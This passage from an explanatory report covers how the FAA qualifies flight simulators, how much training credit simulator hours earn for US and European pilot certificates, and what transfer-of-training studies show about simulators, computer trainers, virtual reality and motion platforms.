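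One way to fix this is to find the physical cause. The engineers discover that the simulated engines lose too much thrust as the aeroplane speeds up, and they replace the faulty figures with the engine maker's data. The simulator now passes on both counts, but they must repeat the climb and engine-failure tests because the correction has changed those results too.

The quicker fix is to tune the model to the test. The engineers leave the thrust figures alone and add a forward push, about 3 per cent of the jet's starting acceleration, that acts only at the weight and flap setting used in this test. The simulator passes again and matches the aircraft's time even better than the corrected version does. But just before the pilot raises the nose, it still gains speed about 9 per cent too slowly, and at any other weight the full original error remains. A trainee practising an engine failure close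 to take-off speed would be using a simulator that accelerates wrongly at that moment.

Adjusting a model is normal engineering, and every flight model contains numbers fitted to measurements. An adjustment is legitimate if it represents something real about the aircraft, because it should then also improve the model in untested conditions. The added push is not legitimate, because it does not represent anything real about the aircraft.

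### Why a pass says less about untested conditions

The FAA forbids operators from programming a simulator to be correct only at the test points. The paragraph containing the ban gives no test for detecting this, so evaluators have to rely on other evidence. The QTG must name the source of any data that engineers used to modify the basic aerodynamic model. In the invented example, the normal take-off test at a lighter weight would probably expose the added push, unless the engineers had also tuned the simulator for that test.

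Even a sound model has been tested at only a few points. The FAA requires the normal take-off to be tested at two loadings, one close to the maximum weight and one light with the centre of gravity towards the tail. Most real flights fall between the two. Engineers test the response in roll by moving the control about a third of its travel, although a pilot in trouble might move it all the way. Crosswind data need to reach only 60 per cent of the aircraft's published crosswind figure.

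Within normal flight, engineers have good reasons to trust the model between these points. Aerodynamic forces mostly change smoothly, and the model uses the same set of numbers to produce the results of many tests. If it gave the wing too much lift, for example, the error would tend to appear in the take-off, the climb and the landing. Twenty matches are therefore much better evidence if they come from one consistent model than if engineers tuned each one separately.

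That reasoning is weaker where the forces change quickly. Close to the runway, ground effect grows rapidly as the aeroplane descends. One method the FAA accepts for measuring it is to fly level at three heights, about 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the wingspan. For an aeroplane with a 35-metre wingspan, the lowest pass would put the wheels 3.5 metres above the runway, and the model would have to extrapolate below that. The landing tests cover the remaining height, but only for the landings the test crew made. Beyond the stall, where flight data are often missing, the FAA drops numerical tolerances and requires only the correct trend.

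Because each measurement has its own tolerance, the tests can also miss a combined error. A simulator could land 3 knots too fast with its nose 1.5 degrees too high and stay within both tolerances, even though a pilot experiences both errors at once.

Most of these tests replay a fixed set of control inputs, so they may miss problems that arise when a pilot reacts to what the simulator does. For example, if the controls are slightly too sensitive and the picture slightly late, the pilot may over-correct, then over-correct the other way.

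### What pilots check

After the operator's pilot has flown the required tasks and noted any exceptions, an FAA pilot assesses the simulator separately. These functions and subjective tests cover a flight from engine start to shutdown, including emergencies, as well as the airport scenery, sounds, vibrations and instructor's controls.

Flying the simulator is the best way to find faults in how its parts work together. A pilot will notice a switch that works backwards, a missing warning light, or a touchdown bump that comes before the wheels appear to reach the runway. In one of the FAA's sample routines, the autopilot flies an approach, and the evaluator freezes the simulation five, three and two miles from the runway to check which lights are visible. The evaluator later watches an automatic landing in clear weather to check whether the visual display gives enough sense of depth and rate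 of descent. For windshear training, the FAA pilot flies at least two scenarios, one that a pilot can survive with correct technique and one that must end in a crash.

Evaluators can still miss faults in anything that is not on their list. For years, operators used airport scenery that no authority routinely evaluated. The FAA recognised that qualified simulators might be giving pilots wrong visual references, and ordered operators to bring the scenery they used up to a common standard by May 2009.

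Pilots' judgement matters most for motion, because a platform cannot copy the aircraft's movements. When an aeroplane accelerates along a runway, its occupants feel a push in the back for half a minute or more. A platform accelerating the same way would run out of travel almost at once, so the simulator moves it forward briefly and then tilts it backwards, letting gravity supply the push. The tilting is a false cue, so engineers try to keep it too slow to notice.

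Motion is the most visible difference between a full flight simulator and a flight training device, but there is no fixed numerical standard for the overall quality of motion cues. The FAA advises tuning the motion by feel from the pilot's seat. Engineers measure how the platform responds at different frequencies, but the FAA leaves it to the operator or the simulator's manufacturer to specify what counts as acceptable. Some details do have numerical standards. At Level D, for instance, at least three of the strongest frequencies in each characteristic vibration must be within 2 hertz of the aircraft's.

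Pilots' opinions can change a measured result. If a vibration matches the aircraft's recording but feels wrong, engineers may alter it and explain why in writing. If engineers have tuned a sound by ear with the FAA's approval, the tuned version can become the reference for later tests, which then check the sound against an earlier opinion. Tuning by ear is reasonable because a recording from one microphone in one aircraft may not capture what a pilot hears.

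Pilots are good at noticing when something in the simulator is missing, out of order or plainly unlike the aircraft. They are less reliable at judging the size of an error, because skilled pilots unconsciously adjust their technique and may then find that the simulator flies normally. Few would notice the extra 90 metres of runway in the invented example. Pilots who notice a fault may also blame the wrong part, since heavy controls, a delayed picture and poor motion can all make the simulated aircraft feel sluggish.

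The choice of pilot adds another weakness. The operator wants its simulator to pass, and it appoints the pilot whose judgement supports its application. The FAA accepts a single pilot, and nobody has to compare the simulator with the aircraft blind or measure how well different pilots agree. The FAA's own pilot provides a second opinion, and operators must let users submit written comments, which can lead to a special evaluation. The main protection, though, is that a simulator must pass both the pilot evaluation and the measured tests, so a pilot's approval cannot excuse a clear failure in the measurements.

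### What the certificate records

If a measurement fails during the evaluation, the FAA's team may repeat the test or allow a change to the QTG. It may also grant a lower qualification level if the results support one. When the simulator passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification. The operator adds the results of the tests the FAA witnessed to the QTG, which then becomes the master guide for repeat testing.

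Besides the aircraft and the level, the statement records details such as the engines, flight instruments and navigation equipment, because a simulator that matches one version of an airliner may not match another. If an operator can convert the device from one model to another, the FAA evaluates each version separately. The statement also lists the operator and any permanent deviations from the standard. To obtain a deviation, an operator or manufacturer must show that its alternative is at least as good as the normal requirement or will not harm the simulator's fidelity.

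The statement also lists the tasks the simulator is qualified for. A Level C simulator normally qualifies for all the standard Level C tasks except any listed as exclusions on the statement. Exclusions are tasks that neither the operator nor the FAA has tested in the simulator and that the operator did not seek to qualify. The FAA gives windshear training and circling approaches as examples.

In a circling approach, the pilot flies towards one runway on instruments and then turns by eye to land on another. The FAA tests this at the maximum landing weight and in the lowest permitted visibility, with the approach and landing directions at least 90 degrees apart. The pilot must be able to keep part of the airport in sight throughout. A simulator with a narrow outside view could make this difficult and still be suitable for ordinary instrument approaches.

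A simulator's statement of qualification can list a task that no FAA pilot has flown in that simulator, because the FAA does not require its evaluators to perform every listed task. For some tasks, the FAA relies on the operator's pilot and on the simulator's results in other tests. The statement also omits much of the airport scenery, which the operator must track separately.

An operator that later wants to use the simulator for an excluded task must have a pilot assess it in that area and submit any changes to the test guide. The simulator must then pass any further evaluation the FAA considers necessary before the agency issues an amended statement.

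## Granting credit for simulator training

A statement of qualification lists the tasks a simulator can support, but the rules on licences and airline training determine the credit a pilot receives. Authorities may count hours in the device towards the minimum a pilot must log, accept particular manoeuvres or tests flown in it, or let it replace the aircraft for a whole course. Student pilots mostly deal with limits on how many simulator hours count, while an experienced airline pilot may qualify to complete a whole course in the simulator.

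### Hours that count towards a minimum

An applicant for a US pilot certificate must log a minimum number of hours, and the FAA lets applicants log some of them in a simulator or other training device. The limit depends partly on where the applicant trains. Applicants can learn from an independent instructor under Part 61 alone, attend a pilot school with FAA-approved courses under Part 141, or go to a training centre under Part 142.

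The table gives the limits, in hours, for aeroplanes. The limits come from the eCFR's *Part 61*, the eCFR's *Aeronautical experience* for private pilots, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aeronautical experience* (2025) for commercial pilots, and the FAA's (2026) letter authorising a family of Redbird trainers as advanced ATDs. An instrument rating allows a pilot to fly in cloud.

| Certificate or rating | Minimum to log | FFS or FTD | FFS or FTD at a Part 142 centre | Advanced ATD | Basic ATD |
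|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot | 40 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Set in the FAA's letter for each model |
| Instrument rating | 40 of instrument time | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Commercial pilot | 250 | 50 | 100 | 50 | None |
| Airline transport pilot | 1,500 | 100, on an approved course | 100, on an approved course | 25, towards instrument time | None |

An approved course at a Part 142 centre also lowers the total hours a pilot must log, to 35 for the private certificate and 190 for the commercial one.

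Outside those centres, a device can supply half the hours for an instrument rating, a fifth for a commercial certificate and about 6 per cent for a private one. The rules don't include a reason for these differences, but the skills involved may explain them. An instrument student learns to fly from displays that even a modest trainer can reproduce, whereas a new private pilot learns to judge height and speed by looking outside and feeling the aeroplane respond. The share for airline transport pilots is probably low instead because most of their 1,500 hours are meant to be experience of real flying rather than lessons.

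For the private and commercial certificates, the course affects simulator credit more than the level of the device does. A Level D simulator counts for no more hours towards a private certificate than an advanced ATD does, and its use is more restricted. Pilots can use a full flight simulator or FTD towards a certificate only within an approved course, whereas an independent instructor can use an ATD under an FAA letter of authorization. Moving the same simulator into a Part 142 course doubles the credit limit for both certificates.

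The type of device matters more under two other rules. An airline transport applicant needs 50 hours in the class of aeroplane concerned, such as multi-engine landplanes. Up to 25 of those hours can come from a full flight simulator on an approved course, but none can come from an FTD or ATD. For the instrument course at a Part 141 school, *Appendix C to Part 141* of the Code of Federal Regulations limits credit for a full flight simulator to 50 per cent of the required flight training hours, for an FTD or advanced ATD to 40 per cent, and for a basic ATD to 25 per cent.

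These numbers are policy judgements, and the FAA has changed them. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes one reversal it lobbied for in *20 hour credit for instrument rating simulator training restored*. In early 2014, an FAA policy statement cut the instrument credit for approved ATDs from 20 hours to 10. The agency tried to restore the old limit through a fast-track rule that December, but two adverse comments forced it to withdraw the rule and start again. It restored the 20 hours in April 2016, for advanced ATDs only.

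The industry would like higher limits. According to Redbird's *What the Part 141 Modernization Report Could Mean for Flight Simulators* (2026), the National Flight Training Alliance sent the FAA 471 pages of recommendations in April 2026, including one to give simulators a much larger role at Part 141 schools. Redbird, which sells such simulators, stresses that the recommendations have no legal force.

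### Manoeuvres and tests in the device

Pilots cannot apply trainer credit to every requirement, even if they have credited hours to spare. Under the letter for the Redbird trainers, a student must meet the minimums for solo flight, night flight, cross-country flight, and take-offs and landings in an aircraft. A private pilot must also spend three hours flying an aeroplane by instruments alone. The FAA's 2018 circular on ATDs, which the FAA still lists as active, lets an instructor teach some of the same skills in the trainer first, but the student must then repeat them in the air.

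The limits on tests depend more on the class of device. A pilot can take the practical test for an instrument rating in a suitable full flight simulator or FTD. In an FTD, the test may include only two instrument approaches, one with precise guidance down to the runway and one without. The FAA doesn't allow practical tests in ATDs, even for the instrument rating, though an advanced ATD can supply half the hours for that rating. A pilot whose instrument skills have lapsed can do part, but not all, of the required proficiency check in an advanced ATD.

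US airlines can use a Level B simulator in place of an aircraft for only a few purposes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix H to Part 121*, pilots can use one to keep up their recent experience of take-offs and landings, to train for night take-offs and landings, and to make the landings in a proficiency check. The FAA excludes check landings that rely on an enhanced flight vision system, which shows the pilot a sensor image of the runway.

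A single simulator session can also earn credit twice. If an airline pilot passes the airline's regular proficiency check, the FAA accepts it as proof of flying skill for an airline transport certificate or a new type rating, provided that an FAA inspector or an examiner with the right authority gives the check.

The FAA requires a simulator for some training. Before taking the theory test for a multi-engine airline transport certificate, a pilot must complete 30 hours of classes and 10 hours in qualified devices. At least six of the ten must be in a Level C or higher simulator of a turbine aeroplane weighing 40,000 pounds (about 18 tonnes) or more. The pilot uses that time to practise stalls, recovery from upsets, and flying in icing, thunderstorms and gusting crosswinds. The other four hours cover navigation computers and automatic flight, and need only a Level 4 device. The FAA can waive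 the weight requirement if another device would serve the same purpose.

### Replacing the aircraft completely

A US airline can do all its pilot flight training and checking in a Level C or D simulator, with much the same exceptions as Phase III had in 1980. The pilot must still gain and consolidate supervised operating experience, pass a line check (an assessment during airline flying) and inspect a real aeroplane inside and out.

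The airline gets this credit only if the FAA has approved its advanced simulation training programme. The airline must explain in the programme how it will combine its full simulators with simpler devices. It must also give each crew at least four hours of line-oriented flight training, in which the crew flies complete trips as it would in service. One trip runs normally from leaving the gate to arriving at another airport, and another includes faults and emergencies. On these trips, pilots have to manage their workload and monitor each other, which they might never need to do in a session of separate manoeuvres.

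The credit also depends on the instructors. Each instructor must have at least a year's experience, either instructing in an approved programme or flying as captain or co-pilot on an aeroplane of the same group. Instructors must also keep flying or observing airline trips on the type they teach. An instructor who worked only in the simulator could gradually forget how it differs from the aeroplane. Instructors must have at least four hours of training each year, which covers the simulator's limitations as well as its controls.

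The FAA now gives the two highest levels, C and D, the same credit under *Appendix H to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the 2006 text of the appendix, however, credit at Level C depended on the pilot's background. For example, a co-pilot could do initial training and checking at Level C only with the flying experience required for an airline transport certificate. The 2006 text listed no such conditions for Level D.

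In Europe, a course for a type rating on an aeroplane that needs two pilots must include at least 32 hours of simulator training, at least 16 of them in a full flight simulator. Under the new European system, some courses will be able to get permission to go below the 16-hour minimum. On a zero flight time course, the pilot trains only in simulators before first flying the aircraft.

To join such a course, a pilot needs 500 hours or 100 sectors (individual flights) of experience if the simulator is Level D, and 1,500 hours or 250 sectors if it is Level C. European regulators in effect accept a better simulator in place of 1,000 hours of experience. US and European technical standards for the two levels are similar, so this difference in credit probably reflects the regulators' judgement more than any difference between the machines.

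### An instrument student with an advanced ATD

Suppose a private pilot with no instrument time is training for an instrument rating with an independent instructor and one of the Redbird trainers. The student needs 40 hours of instrument time and spends 30 hours in the trainer. The 30 hours and the figures below are invented for this example.

Four of those hours were solo practice, which earns no credit towards the rating because an authorised instructor must provide the instrument time. For another two hours, the instructor set clear weather so the student could practise circuits of the airport by looking outside. The student can log these as instruction received, but not as instrument time, which counts only when the display shows instrument conditions and the pilot flies by instruments alone.

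That leaves 24 hours of valid instrument time, of which 20 count towards the rating. The FAA sets no limit on how long a student may train in an ATD, so the other four hours are legitimate practice, but the student still needs 20 hours of instrument time in an aeroplane.

That flying must include at least three hours with an instructor within the two calendar months before the test. It must also include a flight of at least 250 nautical miles under instrument flight rules, with an approach at each airport and three different kinds of approach in all. Separately, the student needs 50 hours of cross-country flying as pilot in command, none of which can be done in the trainer.

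Before the test, the examiner should ask for the FAA's letter to check that the hours logged in the trainer are valid. If the student takes the test in the aeroplane, the examiner will see directly whether skills learned in the trainer carry over to flight.

The next table shows how the result would change with the device and the course if the student used all the available credit.

| Course and device | Total hours needed | Most hours in the device | Fewest hours in the aeroplane |
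|---|---|---|---|
| Independent instructor, basic ATD | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Independent instructor, advanced ATD | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Part 141 school, advanced ATD | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| Part 141 school, full flight simulator | 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Part 142 centre, full flight simulator or FTD | 40 | 30 | 10 |

With the same advanced ATD, the student at the school finishes in five fewer hours overall but has to fly one more hour in the aircraft. If the school offers a 45-hour course, the limit is still 14 hours, because the FAA applies the percentage to the course length or to its own 35-hour minimum, whichever is shorter. Under Part 61, the 20-hour limit applies to the combined time on all devices, unless the training takes place at a Part 142 centre.

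In all these cases, the FAA counts each hour in the device as a full hour, up to the limit, whether or not the pilot learns as much as in an hour in the aircraft.

### An experienced airline pilot changing type

For example, a European long-haul pilot moving from one large jet to another might have flown 1,200 hours in 160 sectors on the old type. This pilot comfortably qualifies for zero flight time training if the training organisation uses a Level D simulator, but not if it uses Level C, which requires 1,500 hours or 250 sectors. With Level C, the pilot must therefore make some take-offs and landings in the aeroplane before carrying passengers.

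A short-haul pilot with only 450 hours but 300 sectors would qualify at either level. The long-haul pilot has far more flying time, but the course removes practice take-offs and landings, and the short-haul pilot has been on almost twice as many flights, each with a take-off and a landing. Sectors are still an imperfect measure, because only one of the two pilots normally makes each landing.

If the long-haul pilot's course uses Level D, the pilot might spend 12 hours after the theory in a fixed device learning the cockpit and its procedures, then 20 hours in the full flight simulator. This meets both the 32-hour and the 16-hour minimums. If the pilot passes the skill test on 1 March, he or she has until 22 March to make six more take-offs and landings in the simulator with an instructor. Supervised airline flying should normally begin by the same date.

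In the United States, the same pilot would face different conditions. The eCFR's *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* lists five kinds of experience. An applicant with any one of them can take the whole practical test for a jet in a simulator and receive an unrestricted rating. This pilot qualifies by already holding an unrestricted rating on a jet of the same class, regardless of the hours and sectors flown on the old type, and can use either a Level C or a Level D simulator.

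Other pilots can qualify with 500 hours on the new type, 1,000 hours on two different jets of the same class, or a US military appointment as commander of such a jet. The remaining option is 2,000 flying hours in total, including at least 500 in turbine aeroplanes of the same class. Turboprops have turbine engines, so an experienced turboprop pilot could receive a first jet rating without having flown a jet.

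The FAA uses a pilot's experience as evidence that skills learned in a simulator transfer to the aircraft, which the test cannot show. A pilot who has already moved from simulator training to a real jet has made that transfer at least once. This evidence is indirect, because a pilot might handle one type well and struggle with another, but neither authority relies on it alone.

### Supervised flying after the simulator

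When simulator training replaces all training in the aircraft, the main safeguard is supervised airline flying. If the pilot has learned in the simulator to level off too late before touchdown, the supervisor will probably notice within the first few landings and can take control. Airline flying also exposes the pilot to things that simulator sessions tend to simplify, such as busy radio channels, gate delays and weather that an instructor hasn't selected.

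With passengers on board, a mistake could hurt more people than on a practice flight. Regulators accept this risk partly because the pilot has already passed a full test in the simulator, and partly because practice flights had a poor safety record of their own. The US line check also assesses how the pilot works in ordinary service. The pilot must inspect the aeroplane itself because a simulator has no wings or landing gear to walk around.

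Supervised flights are a good check on normal flying, but they rarely show how a pilot handles emergencies. Most pilots will complete them without an engine failure, a fire or a serious encounter with windshear, and no supervisor would create one with passengers aboard. The airline therefore has to rely on what the pilot did in the simulator for those events.

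## Checking whether the credit is earned

A pilot who does well in a simulator may have learned skills that work only in the simulator. Psychologists call the carry-over of skills from simulator to aircraft "transfer of training". Qualification tests cannot measure it because they compare the simulator's behavior with the aircraft's. To measure it, researchers have to train people in the simulator and then test them in the aircraft.

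### Measuring transfer

The basic experiment has two groups of similar trainees, who should be assigned at random. The control group trains only in the aircraft, while the other group trains in the simulator first. Both groups fly the aircraft until they reach the same standard, and the researchers compare how much aircraft time each group needed. Without the control group, the researchers couldn't tell how much aircraft time the simulator-trained pilots would have needed if they had skipped the simulator. Ideally, the check pilots who apply the standard don't know which group a trainee belongs to.

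The usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio (TER), the aircraft time saved per hour spent in the simulator:

TER = (C − E) / S

C and E are the average times the control group and the simulator group spent in the aircraft, and S is the time the simulator group spent in the simulator. If the control group needs 10 hours and the simulator group needs 7 hours after 5 in the simulator, the ratio is (10 − 7) / 5, or 0.6, so each simulator hour has saved 36 minutes of flying. Researchers can count attempts at a manoeuvre instead of hours. A negative ratio means the simulator group needed more aircraft time than the control group.

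Some studies report the percentage of aircraft time saved, which is 30 per cent in this example. That figure leaves out the time spent in the simulator, so it would be the same if the trainees had spent 50 hours there.

The ratio usually falls as simulator time increases. Suppose a third group spends ten hours in the simulator and then needs six in the aircraft. Its ratio for all ten hours is 0.4, but the second five hours saved only one more hour of flying, a ratio of 0.2. A ratio therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many simulator hours the group used.

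The FAA counts each hour in a device as a full hour up to a limit, which in effect assumes a ratio of 1 up to the limit and zero after it. Suppose a student would need exactly 40 hours to learn instrument flying in an aeroplane, and spends 20 hours in a device with an average ratio of 0.6. The device saves 12 hours, so the student still needs 28 in the aeroplane, but under the rules can take the test after 20 hours there.

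This shortfall matters less than it seems, because many students train for much longer than the minimum. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gave the typical training time for an instrument rating as about 70 hours. A student who would need 70 hours in the aeroplane alone would still need 58 hours in the aeroplane after the same 20 hours in the device, well above the legal minimum. Too much credit mainly affects fast learners and students whom an examiner passes too easily.

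### Four groups of beginners

An experiment at the University of Illinois shows how quickly the savings can shrink. In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft. The students also trained in a Piper Cherokee, a small single-engine aeroplane. The table shows average times for students who passed the final flight test.

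| Hours in the trainer | Students who passed | Average hours in the aeroplane | Hours saved | TER for all trainer hours | TER for the added hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The students' first three hours in the trainer saved more than three hours of flying, because an instructor can stop a trainer to explain something or repeat a manoeuvre without flying back to the starting point. The last four hours together saved about 40 minutes. An hour in the trainer cost $16 with an instructor and an hour in the Cherokee cost $22, so another trainer hour was worth paying for only if it saved at least 0.73 hours of flying. The savings fell below that level between the fourth and fifth hours.

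On these figures, the FAA's current limit of 2.5 hours' credit towards a private certificate for training outside a training centre looks cautious, because hour-for-hour credit would have been roughly fair for this trainer up to about seven hours.

The savings are less certain than the table suggests. The university calendar put pressure on slow students to take the test by the end of the semester, and even quick students needed about 25 hours to cover the syllabus, so students' hours before the test varied less than their ability. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's learning curve reached the passing standard. These estimates gave almost the same average savings, but individual students varied so much that chance could easily have produced differences of that size. The averages also exclude students who failed, including seven of the 17 in the 11-hour group. If that group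 lost more of its slow learners than the others did, its average looks better than it should.

Povenmire and Roscoe had tested the same model of trainer at the same university in 1969. Then, 11 hours in the trainer saved 11 hours of flying, a ratio of 1. In the later experiment, 11 hours saved 7.2 hours by the comparable measure, a ratio of 0.65. The difference could be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the trainer had become less effective. In 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors liked them. By 1972 the trainers often broke down, and instructors tended to save them for days when the weather was too bad to fly, by which time students had often finished most of their flying lessons. If that explanation is right, the ratio depends as much on the course as on the machine, and inspecting the machine alone could not predict it.

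### Personal computers and the ten-hour credit

In the 1990s the FAA had to decide whether to credit training on personal computers fitted with aircraft-style controls, the forerunners of today's ATDs. It paid for a larger experiment at Illinois, in which Taylor, Lintern and colleagues studied 144 students on a two-semester instrument course (*Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, 1997). Their device was a 60-megahertz computer with a 20-inch screen, a control yoke, rudder pedals and a separate radio panel. Students in the device group had to master each new task on the computer before repeating it to the same standard in the aeroplane.

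The results varied widely from lesson to lesson. The next table gives average hours for five lessons. An instrument landing system guides a pilot to the runway with radio beams, and a non-directional beacon is an older, less precise aid.

| Lesson | Control group, aeroplane | Device group, aeroplane | Device group, computer | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First instrument skills and steep turns | 1.52 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
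| First instrument landing system approaches | 2.40 | 1.74 | 2.05 | 0.32 |
| Review of those approaches two lessons later | 2.12 | 2.24 | 1.20 | −0.10 |
| First use of non-directional beacons | 1.63 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 0.22 |
| Late review of approaches and holding patterns | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.12 | −0.31 |

Students gained most from the computer when a task was new. None of the negative results was statistically significant, so they are probably noise. The low ratios for review lessons also reflect a limit in the measurement. By then, students in the control group usually met the standard on their first or second attempt in the aeroplane, so the computer could save them almost no attempts. But when students returned to one type of approach a semester later, those who had first reviewed it on the computer needed about 15 per cent fewer attempts in the air.

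Over both semesters, the device group finished in 47.4 aeroplane hours and the control group in 51.3. GAO calculated that the students had spent 26.5 hours on the device to save 3.9 in the aeroplane, which gives a ratio of about 0.15 aeroplane hours saved per device hour. Taylor and colleagues had used the device for some tasks where it might not help, to learn its limits. They estimated that about 11 well-chosen hours would have saved as much, which would raise the ratio to about 0.35, but they didn't test that shorter programme.

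A student could save money even at the lower ratio. The aeroplane cost $69 an hour to rent and the computer $5, so without counting the instructor's pay, the computer saved money at any ratio above about 0.07. A device can therefore be a very good purchase for a flying school even if it saves far less flying than the rules credit it with.

The FAA approved such devices in 1997 for up to ten hours of instrument credit, the same limit it now sets for a basic ATD. In its circular, the FAA cited an assurance from the director of the Illinois study that every permitted task had shown either positive transfer or no statistically significant negative transfer. A task would meet that condition even if practicing it on the computer had no effect.

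The FAA also relied on a study at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that compared two computer-based devices with an older, approved trainer and found no very large differences. That study had no control group trained only in the aeroplane, so it could not show whether any of the three devices was useful. Neither study tested how many hours to credit. According to GAO, the FAA chose ten hours as a compromise between proposals that ranged from zero to 20, and manufacturers had told the agency that they needed some credit to sell their equipment. The FAA had earlier set the 20-hour limit for the older trainers by professional judgement, and had never sponsored a study of how well those trainers worked.

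FAA officials told GAO that the flight test would catch anyone left poorly trained by the devices. Several training experts disagreed, because a flight test measures a pilot's performance on a single day.

Later research has not settled how many hours to credit. Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2005), in *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of a Flight Training Device (FTD)*, looked for the point at which more time in a device stopped helping. Students who trained in the device flew less before their tests than the control group did, but there were too few of them to show the benefit convincingly. Rantanen and Talleur, in *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, reviewed 19 transfer studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw a clear conclusion about how best to use ground trainers.

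### Virtual reality

A virtual-reality headset can give a cheap trainer a view in every direction, which 1990s computers could not do. The recent evidence is promising, but it comes from weaker experiments than the older ones at Illinois.

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of virtual reality-integrated flight training compared to traditional methods*, used records from a university flying programme to compare a course that included virtual reality with a traditional one. Students on the virtual reality course needed fewer flight hours to complete a rating, and similar proportions of both groups passed the flight test. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers didn't assign students to the courses at random. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as their instructors, the weather or the rest of the syllabus, so the result doesn't show how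 much of the saving came from virtual reality.

The FAA has also tested whether aeroplane pilots can use virtual reality to learn to fly helicopters. *FAA VR-HeliSTART (Virtual Reality-Helicopter Simulator Training for Airplane to Rotorcraft Transition)* (2026) describes a 15-week study at Marshall University in West Virginia. Eleven pilots trained in a virtual-reality Airbus H125 simulator with a small motion platform. After each of three four-week blocks, evaluators tested them on manoeuvres from a list of 36, in the simulator and in a real H125.

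Hovering is a demanding test of transfer because a helicopter near the ground drifts and turns unless the pilot keeps correcting it. In this part of the study, Sotiropoulos-Georgiopoulos and Johnson (2026) found that all the pilots could perform most of the hovering manoeuvres on their first helicopter flight without the instructor intervening, though sometimes below the required standard. Further simulator practice improved their hovering in the simulator but did not appear to improve it in the helicopter.

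Evaluators tested the same pilots several times in both the simulator and the helicopter, and found that the pilots kept improving in the simulator during later sessions without a matching improvement in the helicopter. A training centre that looked only at simulator scores would have concluded that those sessions were working. The pilots may by then have been adapting to details of the simulator that differ from the helicopter, such as its visual display or its response to small control movements.

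All 11 pilots trained in the simulator, so the study provides no TER. It shows that people can begin learning to hover in virtual reality, but measuring how many helicopter hours this saves would have required a control group. The study is also weak evidence about complete beginners, because it had only 11 volunteers and they could already fly aeroplanes.

### Motion as a test case

Every full flight simulator must have a motion platform, and at Levels C and D the platform must have six axes. If the levels reflect what pilots need in order to learn, pilots who train with motion should fly better afterwards than those who train without it.

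Pilots feel two kinds of motion. Disturbance motion comes from an event the pilot did not cause, such as a gust or an engine failure, and the pilot may feel it before seeing its effect on the instruments or in the outside view. Manoeuvre motion results from the pilot's own control inputs, so the pilot already expects it. Motion should therefore help most with disturbances.

The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center tested the effect of simulator motion for the FAA. When its programme began, decades of research had failed to show that motion improved the transfer of training to a real aeroplane. For *The Effect of Simulator Motion on Pilot Training and Evaluation* (2000), Go, Bürki-Cohen and Soja tested and trained experienced airline pilots in a Level C simulator with a wide, high-quality view. Half flew with the motion on and half with it off. According to Aviation Focus' *A Summary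 of Studies on the Effect of Motion in Flight Simulators* (2018), the researchers did not tell the pilots the purpose of the tests or whether the motion platform was working.

Both groups then took a final test in the simulator with the motion on. Researchers call this quasi-transfer, because the simulator stands in for the aircraft. They chose it because some of the manoeuvres were too dangerous to practise in a real aeroplane, such as an engine failure at about the speed at which the pilot can no longer safely stop on the runway. A simulator also lets researchers give every pilot the same weather and failure at the same moment, and record every control movement. Researchers at the University of New South Wales used quasi-transfer to study virtual reality in *Enhancing Pilot ‘Mission’ Projection Through a Virtual Reality Flight Simulator* (2026).

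Quasi-transfer cannot reveal a fault that the training device and the test device share. If a platform gives a false cue in both sessions, pilots who have learned to follow the cue will do well in the test but badly in the aircraft. In the Volpe experiments, this effect should have favoured the pilots who trained with motion, since they took their final test in the conditions they had practised in.

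*The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* (Bürki-Cohen and Go, 2005) summarises the first two Volpe experiments on recurrent training. For pilots who already knew the aeroplane and had a modern visual system, motion had only a minimal effect on performance when tested and did not improve training.

This is significant evidence against requiring motion for recurrent training, partly because the engine failure was a disturbance, the kind of event where motion was most likely to help. But the groups were small. *Simulator Fidelity*, by Bürki-Cohen, Boothe and colleagues, reports that the final engine-failure test included 16 pilots trained with motion and 18 trained without it. With groups of that size, a standard statistical comparison on any single measure has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, roughly the gap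 between an average pilot and one who outperforms 84 per cent of the group. The test could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, can detect smaller effects. AVweb's *Simulator Training* cites one from 2005 that pooled seven usable studies and found a slight benefit from motion, 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A single experiment would need about 600 pilots in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

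In a broader 2012 meta-analysis, which AVweb also describes, de Winter, Dodou and Mulder concluded that motion mattered more for people with no flying experience who were learning to handle disturbances than for experts learning manoeuvres. This is compatible with the Volpe results, since experienced pilots can fill in a missing cue from memory.

Simulator credit often matters most for pilots who fall between these two groups. Airline pilots changing to a new type have flown for years but don't know how the new aircraft behaves. A newly licensed co-pilot on a first jet is closer to a novice. The Volpe result for recurrent training can't safely be extended to either kind of pilot.

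Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used a much larger simulator in place of the aircraft. In *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, 61 general aviation pilots practised four difficult airliner tasks. One group had no motion, two had the motion of a six-legged platform like those in training simulators (one small, one large), and the fourth had the full motion of the Ames machine, which can travel about ten times as far. All four groups then repeated the tasks with full motion.

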